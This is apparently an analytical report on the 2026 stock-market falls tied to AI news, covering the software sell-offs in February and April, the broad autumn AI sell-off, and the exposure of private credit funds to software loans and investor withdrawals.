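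Estimates of the early-2026 losses cover different periods and groups of companies. Fortune (2026) reports that software companies lost $2 trillion "last week", but the analysts' note it quotes gives this as the loss over 12 months, in which the sector fell 34%. iTiger's *The $1.6 Trillion Meltdown That Swept Through Software Stocks* counts losses since the start of the year. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* attributes the $285 billion loss to the S&P software index, whereas Easton and colleagues apply the figure to software, financial-services and asset-management shares together. For the full week, Advisor Perspectives (2026) gives a loss of $611 billion for 164 companies in those three sectors.

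| Loss | Companies | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $285 billion | Software, financial services and asset management | 3 February | Easton and colleagues |
| Nearly $300 billion | 138 companies in a State Street software and services fund | 3 February | InvestmentNews |
| $611 billion | 164 companies in software, financial services and asset management | 2–6 February | Advisor Perspectives |
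| $830 billion | S&P 500 software and services index | 28 January – 4 February | ITPro |
| About $1 trillion | S&P 500 software and services index | 28 January – 5 February | Singh and Ahmed |
| $1.6 trillion | State Street software and services fund | Since the start of 2026 | iTiger |
| About $2 trillion | Software sector | 12 months to early February | Fortune |

Adding these figures together would count the same losses several times. A company such as Salesforce can appear in most of the rows.

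The dates also weaken the claim that the plugins caused the whole fall. Seven straight daily losses ending on 5 February must have begun on 28 January, two days before Anthropic released the plugins. Microsoft, which is in the index, published its results that week and disclosed that only 15 million people were paying for its AI assistant, Copilot. Ford and Reinicke (2026), in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path*, count this among the industry's disappointing results. Even if all $300 billion lost on 3 February had come from this index, it would be little more than a third of the $830 billion.

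### The reaction to Claude Mythos in April

On Thursday 9 April 2026, the iShares software fund fell 3.9% and closed at its lowest level since November 2023. It had lost more than 27% since the start of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes ‘Dashed on the Rocks’* (2026). An index of SaaS companies, which includes fewer non-subscription businesses, had lost almost 40%.

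Tech Newsday's *Software stocks fall as Anthropic unveils latest AI model* (2026) links the day's fall to Claude Mythos, a new model that Anthropic said could find and exploit software flaws better than most human experts. Palantir, ServiceNow and Intuit lost between 6% and 8%. Salesforce lost 3%, the largest fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average on a day when the broader market rose.

Anthropic had judged Mythos too dangerous to release and gave access to only about 50 organisations. Almost no company could have replaced its software with Mythos that spring, so investors must have been reacting to what later models might do. This makes the episode a clearer example of investors reacting to capability news than the one involving the plugins, which customers could use at once.

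It is still uncertain how much of the fall Mythos caused. The SaaS index had already fallen about 4.4% that week before it lost another 4.8% on Thursday, for a total loss of 9%. Either investors took several days to react to Mythos, or something else was also driving the shares down. The broader market rose, so a general scare about the economy or the US–Iran war is an unlikely explanation.

### Revaluation, overreaction or an excuse to sell

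Under per-user pricing, a software company can lose revenue without losing a customer. Suppose a customer has 1,000 employees and pays $600 a year per employee. If AI lets 800 people do the same work, the bill drops from $600,000 to $480,000. Jonathan McMullan of the asset manager Schroders cited this threat as a reason investors were marking down software shares. McMullan added that the speed of AI progress makes long-term valuations harder to defend.

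Even a modest lasting loss of this kind can justify a large fall in price. In the earlier valuation example, a 25% fall, like that of the software index from 12 January to 23 February, corresponds to a drop in expected growth from 5% to about 3.7%. An investor would only have to believe that AI will lower the industry's annual growth by about 1.3 percentage points.

Those who thought the market had overreacted noted that ServiceNow and Salesforce had so far neither missed their earnings targets nor reported losing customers to AI. Struta (2026) reports that Paul Wick of Seligman Investments saw no sign that large companies were dropping their software suppliers for tools they had built with AI. Analysts at the research firm Gartner wrote that the plugins could disrupt individual tasks but not replace the systems that run a company's critical operations.

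These observations are accurate, but they are weak evidence about the right share price. Companies sign software contracts for a year or more, so the sellers' revenue would hold up for some time even if customers had already decided to leave. Gartner's distinction is more useful because it suggests which companies' shares investors should not have sold. A company whose product holds a customer's accounts is harder to replace than one whose product mainly helps people draft documents.

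In a few early cases, companies also replaced a supplier's software. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* describes how the AI coding company Cursor built its own system for managing web pages and stopped paying a supplier called Sanity, saving tens of thousands of dollars. Sanity replied that its product helps teams work together in ways that Cursor's system does not. Cursor employs expert programmers and sells AI coding tools, so its choice is a poor guide to what a hospital or an insurer would do.

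In the third interpretation, the AI news prompted investors to sell shares they already disliked. SaaS companies had grown by about 30% a year during the pandemic, but growth then slowed sharply and had not recovered. Many of them also paid staff heavily in new shares, which reduces existing shareholders' stakes. Daniel Skelly of Morgan Stanley called the fall of 3 February "just the latest episode" in a trend that had begun the year before.

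The timing partly supports this reading. The iShares fund lost 15% in January, when the plugins were public for only one trading day, and had lost more than 27% by 9 April. About half of the decline therefore came before investors had much chance to react to the plugins. But the earlier weakness was also related to AI. Struta notes that companies had been moving their technology budgets from ordinary software to AI, and that layoffs reduced the number of paying users. Skelly also attributed the trend to continuing fears of AI disruption.

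The best-supported account combines the first and third readings. Investors had been lowering their valuations of software companies for months, largely because of AI, and particular announcements then sped this up for the companies they seemed to threaten most. The plugins convincingly explain the record fall at Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, but not the sector's year-long decline.

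Later prices count against the view that investors merely panicked. The rebounds of 6, 9 and 24 February did not last, and the shares were lower in April than in any of the weeks when analysts called the fall excessive. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Opus 4.6 and Mythos gave investors new reasons to sell, which could have kept prices down even if the first fall was excessive.

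### How far the two episodes went

Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson said that falling prices in February created momentum that led other people to sell. That alone is not forced selling, since investors who follow a trend are free to stop. Some hedge funds had made $24 billion in 2026 by betting against software shares, according to a CNBC figure in Opening Bell Daily (2026). *Options traders pile into tech hedges after software rout* (Goyder, 2026) describes other investors buying options that would pay out if technology shares fell further. Buying such protection is a precaution that can reduce the need to sell later.

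On Friday 30 January, the day Anthropic released the plugins, silver fell by nearly 30%. BIS found that margin calls and the daily trades of leveraged exchange-traded funds made the fall worse. Funds that lost money on silver might have sold software shares to raise cash, but they would then have sold other shares as well. Over the months around the crash, banks, energy companies and industrial companies led the market's gains.

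The first of the four stages from a price fall to instability is a lasting fall in a sector's shares. The DeepSeek episode barely counts as this stage. The software sell-off clearly reached it, but not the second stage, a fall in the whole market. In the year to 6 February, the S&P North American software index lost more than 20% while the S&P 500 was flat, and on 9 February the S&P 500 closed just below its record. Eight of the S&P 500's 11 sectors rose from late October to early February.

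An index can stay level despite a large fall in one sector if investors move their money into other shares instead of withdrawing it. If software makes up 10% of an index and falls by 20%, the other companies need to gain only 2.2% on average to offset the loss. BIS observed that the prices of individual shares had become far more volatile than the index. The software sell-off hardly affected investors in broad funds, but those who had borrowed to buy software shares could have lost everything.

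Evidence of the third and fourth stages is limited to the companies that finance software firms. Some loans to technology companies fell to distressed prices and investors withdrew money from private credit funds, but spreads in the much larger corporate bond market stayed close to their historical norms.

A flat index does not guarantee that the rest of the market will hold up. A Deutsche Bank analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) compared the sell-off with the one in 2000, when other shares offset the fall in technology shares for some time before the S&P 500 ended the year more than 10% lower. Other sectors can offset losses in software only while investors are willing to buy shares in them, and investors would be less willing if shares in the companies building AI also began to fall.

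## Case report: the AI sell-off of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, shares in the companies building AI fell, and most other shares fell with them. The Nasdaq Composite, a broad index weighted towards technology companies, closed at a record on 6 October. By 20 November it had lost 17.9% and Nvidia had lost 47.5%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Two weeks later the index had regained about a third of its loss. During the same months, AI developers released some of their strongest models and proved famous theorems, so the episode is a useful test of whether capability announcements can cause a market-wide fall.

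### From the September warnings to the first heavy selling

The first fall came on Monday 14 September, after the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development. AI-related shares dropped in early Asian trading, according to Reuters' *AI-linked Asian stocks slump after top lab CEOs call for slowing down* (2026), and the Nasdaq-100 lost 1.2% in early US trading. Chip makers fell most, which makes sense if slower development means fewer chip orders. Reuters' *AI risk warnings rattle global markets* (2026) also mentions the industry's growing reliance on debt at a time of rising bond yields. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite lost 147 points, only about 0.6%.

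In the same week, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time in more than three years, which made borrowing to build data centres more expensive. NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) lists the rate rise among the causes of November's losses. But the Nasdaq reached its record about three weeks after the warnings and the rate rise, so neither can on its own explain the later fall.

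Heavy selling began in mid-October, when hedge funds cut their technology holdings at the fastest pace in at least a decade, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash tech exposure at fastest pace in a decade*. By the start of November, they had reversed all their net purchases of AI shares since the beginning of 2025 in five trading days (Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds unwind AI bets as tech selloff accelerates*). The Straits Times describes particular unease about "neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that rent out computing power and need to raise money to build more. Shares in both lost at least half their value between 6 October and 5 November.

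### The election and the fall of 5 November

On 3 November the Democratic Party won both chambers of Congress after promising tougher rules for AI and a slower build-out of data centres. It also won governorships in states with many data-centre projects, including Texas. The next day, data-centre shares fell but the wider market had its best day in three months, according to Associated Press' *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026).

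Almost everything connected with AI fell on Thursday 5 November. The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5%, its worst day since April 2025, and an index of semiconductor shares lost 12%. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put around 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected in 2028 at risk. Investors also worried about financing for the neoclouds, and Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points, Dow Slides 1,833 Points in Tech Rout* cites high valuations as another concern.

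The election explains which stocks fell better than it explains when they fell. Investors knew most of the results on Wednesday morning, yet the worst selling came on Thursday. They may have needed a day to think about the new governors, whom Michael O'Rourke of the brokerage JonesTrading singled out as the lasting problem for data centres. Alternatively, Wednesday's losses may have led some funds to sell more on Thursday.

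### Two different falls in one week

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on Thursday 12 November, amid a personal scandal. The Nasdaq fell on Friday but finished the week higher, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops Friday on Nvidia Fallout But Ends the Week Up*. Technology shares in the S&P 500 lost 1.7% that Friday, while six of the index's 11 sectors rose (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026)).

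The following week was far worse. The table splits that week at Thursday's close, using index levels from Xinhua and two ABC News reports, *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) and *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026).

| Index | 16–19 November | 20 November | Whole week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | −5.0% | −5.3% | −10.0% |
| S&P 500 | −5.1% | −3.7% | −8.6% |
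| Dow Jones (30 large companies) | −6.2% | −1.9% | −8.0% |
| Russell 2000 (small companies) | −4.9% | −2.8% | −7.5% |

Until Thursday, the Dow lost more than the Nasdaq, and small companies lost about as much. A scare confined to AI should have hit the Nasdaq hardest, so investors were probably also reacting to something that affects all companies, most likely interest rates. US inflation had been higher than expected, and traders became almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise rates again in December.

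On Friday 20 November the losses were concentrated in AI. Nvidia fell 14%, the memory-chip maker Micron about 14% and the semiconductor index 10.7%. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达暴跌14%，Anthropic IPO次日险破发，AI交易雪崩，纳指跌超5%* (2026), a Chinese account of the day, attributes the falls to doubts about the return on AI spending, uncertainty at Nvidia, expected rate rises and the unwinding of crowded trades (positions that many funds held at once). A short seller, which profits when a share falls, had also published a report on Advanced Micro Devices the day before, and on Friday Reuters reported that the US securities regulator was examining possible accounting problems at Nvidia. Nvidia's shares had fallen just over 6% before the Reuters report and were soon down more than 10%.

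Investors had hoped that Anthropic's stock-market listing on Thursday would improve the mood. The company sold shares at $83 each, and they closed 17% higher on the first day. On Friday they fell 8.5%. Mark Hackett of the financial company Nationwide called the listing a turning point in sentiment. But the market had already fallen 2% on Thursday, and it is just as plausible that Anthropic fell on Friday because investors were selling everything related to AI.

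The best evidence for any single cause came on Monday 23 November, when Nvidia reinstated Huang and its shares rose 30%, recovering the previous week's entire loss of 22.9%. Little else about Nvidia's business can have changed over the weekend, so Huang's absence probably caused much of that week's fall. It cannot explain the whole decline, because the shares were already about 27% below their record the day before the resignation.

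### Why the published figures differ

Press reports put the Nasdaq's decline at between "nearly 12%" and 17.9%. The figures are consistent, because they all measure the fall from the record close of 6 October, but to different dates. That close works out at about 27,550 points. In the table, the level for 5 November comes from Stanciuc and the level for 4 December from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026).

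| Close | Nasdaq Composite | Below the record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November | 24,315 | 11.7% |
| 13 November | 25,136 | 8.8% |
| 19 November | 23,879 | 13.3% |
| 20 November | 22,618 | 17.9% |
| 27 November | 24,130 | 12.4% |
| 4 December | 24,187 | 12.2% |

*Nasdaq Dives 1,261 Points as Anthropic, AI Stocks Sink* (Venema, 2026) reports a 1,261-point drop on 20 November, which matches these levels. The S&P 500 was 11.6% below its record that day. It then gained 5.6% in its best week since April 2025, according to *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (KSL, 2026). By 4 December the Nasdaq was back almost exactly where it had closed on 5 November. Chip makers did worse, losing about a quarter over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

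Some accounts also disagree about facts. *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (Deutscher, 2026) dates Huang's resignation to 17 November and gives Nvidia's closing price the day before as $173.73. But Nvidia fell on each of the seven trading days from 12 to 20 November and had already closed at about $163 on the 13th, so $173.73 was the close on 11 November, which confirms that Huang resigned on the 12th. Deutscher also gives Anthropic's listing price as $80 and describes the shares as below it on 24 November. Later prices imply a close of about $82 that day, which is below $83 but above $80.

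Deutscher also dates the start of the sell-off to August, although the Nasdaq reached its record high in October. The two dates may be consistent, since some AI shares can start falling while the index is still rising.

### Did capability news move prices?

The table sets the main capability announcements beside what share prices did.

| Date | Announcement | Share prices |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | OpenAI's mathematics results | The Nasdaq closed at a record |
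| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon, for selected users | Hedge funds had been selling AI shares for two weeks |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | The Nasdaq ended the week higher |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | The S&P 500 had its fifth loss in a row |
| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | The Nasdaq fell 5.3% |

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The market's long decline began the next day, but this timing is weak evidence that the manuscripts triggered it. The heavy selling came a week later and hit neoclouds and chip makers hardest, and a model that can do more mathematics gives investors little reason to expect less demand for computing power.

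Gemini 4 Carbon is harder to rule out as a cause. Google opened it to selected users on 28 October, around the time hedge funds were selling the AI shares they had accumulated since early 2025. But the funds had begun cutting their technology holdings earlier that month, so its release can at most have sped up the selling. Gemini 4 Neon came out during a losing streak that began the day Huang resigned.

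Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.2 is the clearest counterexample, because the Nasdaq rose that week. The release may still have had an effect, since shares often rebound after a day like 5 November. But it did not set off another broad fall, even though the market was nervous and the model was one of the strongest public models.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is the announcement easiest to blame for a market fall. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Nasdaq had one of its worst falls of the year on the same day, but the timing alone does not show that investors panicked about the power of AI.

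The pattern of losses does not fit the explanation that Claude's abilities alarmed investors. The heaviest losses were among companies that supply AI developers, whereas alarmed investors should have sold companies whose products Claude could replace, as in February. Anthropic itself fell 8.5% on the day of its success. Half of the week's fall had happened by Thursday's close, before Alpöge released the proof. Nvidia's losses grew after the report about its accounts, which is a far more direct reason to sell its shares than Claude's abilities.

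Monday's rally is another reason not to infer from dates alone that the proof caused Friday's fall. On Saturday 21 November, the community behind Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, certified the proof as correct. When markets reopened on Monday, US shares had their best day since April 2025. The same reasoning from dates would imply that the certification caused the rally.

With so much AI news, a large market fall is likely to coincide with an AI announcement by chance. The Nasdaq fell by more than 500 points on at least seven days between mid-October and 20 November. If notable AI results appear at random on one trading day in five, the chance that at least one of seven large falls lands on such a day is 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79%, even if investors ignore every result.

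### How far the selling spread

The fall reached the second stage, in which the whole market loses value. The S&P 500 lost 4.4% on 5 November. If its AI half fell by 6.4%, as the Nasdaq-100 did, the other half must have lost about 2.4%. On 19 November more than 90% of the shares in the S&P 500 fell. Some of these companies had indirect links to AI. Caterpillar fell about 5% on 20 November because data centres buy its generators. But such links cannot plausibly explain a 7.5% weekly loss across an index of small companies.

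There are limited signs of the third stage, forced selling. Bitcoin fell about 5% on 5 November, and *AI Selloff Triggers Broad Crypto Liquidation Wave* (Jones, 2026) reports forced liquidations of leveraged cryptocurrency positions, which trading platforms or lenders close when the collateral no longer covers the risk. Jones attributes these sales to the fall in technology shares, but the two markets could also have fallen together because investors were retreating from risky assets in general.

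In the first week of November, hedge funds that invest in shares cut their risk at the fastest pace in more than a decade, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity risk at fastest pace in a decade*. EconoTimes' *Goldman U.S. Long-Short Clients Cut Leverage as Tech Leads Net Selling* (2026) reports that US funds that bet on some shares rising and others falling reduced the combined value of their bets from 216.2% of their own money to 207.5%. For a fund with $100 million, that means reducing its bets from about $216 million to $208 million, a cut of about 4%.

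It is unclear how many of these funds had to sell and how many did so as a precaution. 华尔街见闻 suggests that falling prices may have forced investors to cut positions, but it names no fund or lender. Adam Turnquist of LPL Financial said in Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that volatility on 5 November had not reached the extremes historically associated with capitulation, when investors give up and sell in large numbers.

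The early selling may have made the later losses less dangerous. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff* reports that hedge funds lost more than 3% in the week to 20 November, much less than the Nasdaq's 10% fall. Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund leverage hits five-year low amid AI selloff* describes funds that had cut their borrowing sharply by then and were reluctant to buy again. Their caution also left fewer buyers for anyone who had to sell.

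The evidence for the fourth stage, impaired lending, is weaker still. On 5 November the yearly cost of insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt against default for five years reached about $1.27 million. The cost for Intel also set a record, at about $150,000. CoreWeave would find it difficult to borrow more at that price. Intel's shares had fallen sharply on 30 October, so its record may reflect its own problems more than a general shortage of credit.

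Other markets kept working. Anthropic raised more than $93 billion in the worst week of the sell-off, which would hardly have been possible if investors had stopped providing money. The ten-year Treasury yield fell about 11 basis points to 4.94% on 20 November as investors bought government bonds. If funds had been selling Treasuries on a large scale to raise cash, the yield would probably have risen. Neither Bomey nor 华尔街见闻 mentions a failed bond sale or a bank that stopped lending to sound companies.

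### Why this sell-off was broader than the earlier ones

The clearest capability shocks mostly affected a few industries. On the day Nvidia's shares crashed after DeepSeek's release, most shares in the S&P 500 rose. The index was also flat over the year in which software shares fell by more than 20%. The autumn sell-off was much broader, and reports at the time attributed it mainly to interest rates, financing, data-centre policy and Nvidia's leadership.

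This difference is unsurprising, because a new AI product usually helps some businesses and hurts others, whereas higher interest rates reduce the value of nearly all shares. A slowdown in data-centre construction would also reduce spending in the wider economy, which grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the most recent quarter, helped by AI investment.

However, the three episodes took place in different conditions. By November 2026 the Federal Reserve was raising rates, and hedge funds were already selling AI shares. A surprise like DeepSeek might have spread much further in that market than it did in January 2025. The comparison therefore supports the view that money and politics caused the autumn fall, but it does not support the stronger claim that capability news can only cause falls within a sector.

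AI capability may also have contributed indirectly. The company heads who called for slower development in September were worried about what AI might soon be able to do. If such fears make strict laws more likely, a fall that appears to have political causes may partly be a delayed reaction to AI progress. Opposition to data centres is a less convincing example, because the investment manager Bruce Zaro attributed it to their location and their demand for power and water.

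Reported causes are also only informed guesses. Bill Northey of U.S. Bank's wealth management arm said that sentiment had prevailed over fundamentals on 20 November, but that does not explain why sentiment changed that day. Minute-by-minute prices would be better evidence. If they showed most shares falling just after a model release or the Riemann proof, before any other important news, the case that money and politics caused the sell-off would be much weaker.

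Trading records could also overturn this reading if they showed that funds sold unrelated shares to cover losses caused by an AI release. A comparison of companies equally sensitive to interest rates could overturn it too, if those threatened by AI fell further after each release that autumn. A single broad fall after a major release, on a day without other bad news, would show that capability announcements can move the whole market.

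## Balance-sheet data: who would be forced to sell or bear losses

In all three sell-offs, shareholders bore most of the losses and lenders bore few. Whether lenders would avoid heavy losses in a larger shock depends on what they and other investors own and how much of it they bought with borrowed money. Funds and companies report some of this to regulators, so balance sheets can reveal weak points before prices fall. But the reports come out months late, and some lenders disclose very little.

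### Loans to software companies

Many mid-sized software companies borrow from investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets, a form of lending called private credit. BIS's *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026) puts private loans to software-as-a-service (SaaS) companies at over $500 billion at the end of 2025, up from almost $8 billion in 2015. They made up 19% of all direct loans, which funds negotiate directly with borrowers.

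Most of these funds disclose little about their lending. An exception is business development companies (BDCs), US funds that lend to small and mid-sized firms and report every loan to the securities regulator each quarter. *AI disruption in private credit* (Avalos, Cornelli and Eren, 2026) uses data from about 170 BDCs with some $550 billion in assets. They had lent around $115 billion to software companies, about a fifth of all their lending. Much of that $115 billion is probably included in the $500 billion, so adding the two figures would double-count it.

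Lenders liked software companies because they had steady subscription income, high profit margins and little need for equipment. AI can replace some of their products. It can also make it cheaper for new competitors to enter, which can reduce profits even at companies that keep their customers. About three quarters of the BDCs' software lending is in categories such as productivity and automation tools, which AI can replace most directly. The borrowers are mostly mid-sized firms, so the share prices of large listed software companies are only a rough guide to the borrowers' value.

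At the end of 2025, less than 1% of the loans were behind on payments, a smaller share than among the BDCs' other loans. But missed payments are a late sign of trouble, because a company that is losing customers can usually keep paying its lenders for some time. Some loans also allow payment in kind, which means the borrower adds the interest to its debt instead of paying it in cash. A company that owes $100 million at 10% could pay no cash interest for two years without missing a payment, while its debt grew to $121 million.

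Lenders had not charged software companies more for the added risk. By late 2025 software companies paid about the same spread as other borrowers, and spreads on new loans had fallen fastest. Avalos and colleagues offer two explanations. BDCs may lend only to software companies that are as safe as their other borrowers, in which case equal spreads are fair. Or competition between lenders may have pushed spreads too low. Unlisted BDCs, which face the least market scrutiny, lent at lower spreads than listed ones, which gives some support to the second explanation.

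### Had investors priced in the risk?

Two BIS publications from 2026 appear to disagree about whether investors distinguish between business development companies (BDCs) with high and low software exposure. In March, BIS reported that shares in BDCs with high exposure had underperformed shares in those with low exposure by about 5 percentage points since October 2025. In July, Avalos and colleagues found that investors valued the two groups about equally.

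The July publication's figures end in December 2025, whereas the March comparison runs into February 2026 and so includes the heavy selling after Anthropic released its plugins.

The two also measure different things, because the March figure is a change in share prices, while Avalos and colleagues compared the level of prices relative to dividends. Suppose two BDCs each pay a dividend of $2 and trade at $20. If one falls to $19 and the other stays at $20, the first has done 5 percentage points worse, but its price is still 9.5 times its dividend, against 10 for the other. Ordinary differences between BDCs can easily hide such a small gap. If the weaker fund also cuts its dividend by 5%, the gap disappears.

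Avalos and colleagues compared the 17 listed BDCs that had lent most heavily to software with the 17 that had lent least, based on their lending in 2020. A BDC that moved into software after 2020 could therefore be in the low-exposure group, which would make a discount harder to detect.

The March comparison is the better evidence of how investors reacted to the news of early 2026. They distinguished only mildly between lenders. BDC shares fell about 10% on average, while software shares fell almost 30%.

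The loans themselves also began to lose value. Blue Owl Technology Finance Corp. (2026), a listed BDC set up to invest in software, reported that its net asset value, the value of its loans and other assets minus its debts, fell from $17.33 to $16.49 a share in the first quarter of 2026. According to Barchart, the company's chief executive, Craig Packer, attributed more than 80% of the write-down to wider spreads on technology debt and described the borrowers' credit performance as very strong. The extra spread missing from the 2025 data had apparently begun to appear by March.

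### What a wave of defaults would cost

If 10% of the BDCs' software loans defaulted and the lenders recovered half of the money, the loss would be $5.75 billion (10% × 50% × $115 billion), or about 1% of the BDCs' $550 billion of assets. At the same rates, the loss on all $500 billion of private loans to SaaS companies would be $25 billion.

BDCs also borrow, and their shareholders take the first losses. A BDC with one dollar of debt for each dollar of equity (shareholders' money) has twice as many assets as equity, so a 1% loss on its assets costs shareholders 2%. The table applies the same default and recovery rates to BDCs with different amounts of debt and software lending. BDCs can legally borrow up to two dollars for each dollar of equity.

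| Software loans as a share of assets | Loss of equity with no debt | With $1 of debt per $1 of equity | With $2 of debt per $1 of equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% (BDC average) | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 4% | 8% | 12% |

Few BDCs are near the limit. The largest non-traded one, Blackstone Private Credit Fund (BCRED), had 80 cents of debt per dollar of equity in March, according to its *Q1 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). But the IMF estimated in April 2026 that software loans may exceed half of the equity of private credit funds that borrow. A fund with a dollar of debt per dollar of equity reaches that level when software loans make up only a quarter of its assets.

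Banks that lend to BDCs are much better protected than the BDCs' shareholders. If every software loan became worthless, a BDC with average software exposure and a dollar of debt per dollar of equity would lose 42% of its equity but could still repay its lenders in full. Lenders to a fund that specialises in software have less protection.

Software lending is also concentrated. The five largest lenders hold about 37% of the BDCs' software loans, so they would bear about $2.1 billion of the $5.75 billion loss. But large funds can absorb larger losses, so a fund's size matters less than the share of its money in software.

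The overlap between lenders is a greater concern. About 60% of the software lending now goes to companies that borrow from seven or more BDCs, up from under 10% in 2015. Sharing a loan limits what each lender can lose on one borrower, but it also spreads one borrower's trouble across many portfolios at once. BDCs publish their holdings, so when one fund writes down a loan, investors can see which other funds still value it at full price. This may cause correlated repricing of loans that rarely trade.

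The owners of the software companies lose money before any lender does. BCRED reports that its software loans averaged 37% of the borrower's value when it made them. In April it estimated that the borrowers were still worth about twice their loans after the fall in software shares. If a company was worth $100 million when it borrowed $37 million, that implies it is now worth about $74 million. This 26% fall is similar to the fall in listed software shares. The company's value would have to fall by more than half from there before selling it would not raise enough to repay the loan. However, BCRED has an interest in a generous estimate, and buyers may be scarce if many software companies are for sale at once.

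In the first quarter of 2026, the share of BCRED's loans on which it no longer expected to collect all the interest rose from 0.6% to 2.4%, measured at cost. The rise came mainly from loans to Medallia, which makes customer-feedback software, and Affordable Care, which supports dental practices. BCRED does not attribute either company's problems to AI, and an AI release is unlikely to hurt a dental business.

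The harder test may come when borrowers refinance, since lenders will then reassess whether the business can survive. *Private credit roundup*, published by KSL in October 2026, reports that Blue Owl executives regard 2028 as the critical year. They expect stronger borrowers to get extensions on tighter terms, while weaker ones may have to repay much of their debt or hand the company to its lenders. An alarming AI release in 2028 could therefore do more damage than the same release in 2026, when few loans were due.

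### Withdrawals from private credit funds

An investor leaves a listed BDC by selling the shares to someone else, so the fund keeps its cash. A non-traded BDC buys back its own shares at net asset value, so it needs cash when investors leave. About a quarter of the BDCs' software loans are in non-traded funds.

These funds limit withdrawals, usually to 5% of the shares per quarter or 20% per year, according to InvestmentNews' *Blue Owl BDCs limit client buybacks after customers seek to cash out*. Blue Owl tells investors in its technology fund that the board may restrict buybacks at its sole discretion. If investors ask to sell 20% of the shares and the fund buys 5%, someone who asks to sell 1,000 shares can sell only 250 and has to ask again next quarter for the rest.

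In early 2026 many more investors asked to redeem their shares. The table shows the requests at Blue Owl's two non-traded funds as a percentage of each fund's shares. The figures come from AltsWire, KSL and Bloomberg Law's *Blue Owl BDCs Impose Caps After Facing 41%, 22% Requests to Exit* (2026), which cites the funds' letters to investors.

| Quarter | Blue Owl Credit Income | Blue Owl Technology Income |
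|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 5.2% | 15.4% |
| January–March 2026 | 21.9% | 40.7% |
| April–June 2026 | 18.8% | 38.1% |
| July–September 2026 | 16.8% | 39% |

Blue Owl paid out only 5% in each fund in both the first and second quarters. Blackstone met all first-quarter requests from investors in BCRED, which came to 7.9% of the fund's shares, or about $3.8 billion. According to Bloomberg Law's *Blackstone Private Credit Fund Hit by Record Redemptions* (2026), the fund raised its limit to 7%, and Blackstone and its employees put in money to cover the rest. In the second quarter, requests reached about 10%, according to AltsWire, and Blackstone also capped withdrawals, according to a regulatory filing cited in BNN Bloomberg's *Blackstone private credit fund caps withdrawals as redemption requests surge* (2026).

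Across the industry, investors asked to redeem more than $15 billion in the first quarter. Bloomberg Law's *Private Credit BDC Redemptions Exceed Fundraising for First Time* (2026) reports that non-traded business development companies (BDCs) paid back about $7 billion and raised about $5 billion.

AI was one of several reasons for the withdrawals. In its letter, BCRED cited "AI disruption fears" alongside geopolitical turbulence and bad press about private credit. Better evidence comes from a study of 59 funds, *The Fragility of Semi-Liquid Private Credit Funds* (Fang, Goldstein and Zeng, 2026), whose main figures Powell reports in *Semi-liquid private credit funds are facing their first real test*. After worries about software borrowers emerged in mid-2025, quarterly net flows at funds with above-average software lending were lower than at the other funds by 2.7% of net assets. General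 distrust of private credit should have hurt both groups, so the difference suggests that software exposure mattered. But the worries began well before the plugins of January 2026, and no study has isolated the effect of a single AI announcement on withdrawals.

The requests also overstate how many people wanted to leave. An investor who wants to sell 50 shares and expects the fund to fill only a quarter of the request has a reason to ask for 200. Blue Owl said that most third-quarter requests at its larger fund came from investors resubmitting earlier ones. According to Octus, all the first-quarter requests at that fund came from 10% of its investors.

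Bloomberg Law's *Blue Owl BDC Investors Rebuff Boaz Weinstein’s Buyout Offer* (2026) reports that investors in another Blue Owl fund tendered less than 1% of their shares to two firms that offered to buy at a steep discount. However, these investors had less need to accept a low price because Blue Owl had sold $1.4 billion of assets from three BDCs in February, partly to return money to them. 9fin argues that this fund was returning money faster than a typical BDC.

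### Whether the caps prevent a run

Caps slow withdrawals, but an investor who fears further losses still does better by leaving first. Suppose a fund has 100 shares with a reported value of $25 each, but its loans are worth only $23 a share. If it buys back five shares at $25, the remaining 95 are worth about $22.89 each. The remaining investors lose little in one quarter, but their losses grow if the fund keeps overvaluing its loans and buying back shares at the inflated price.

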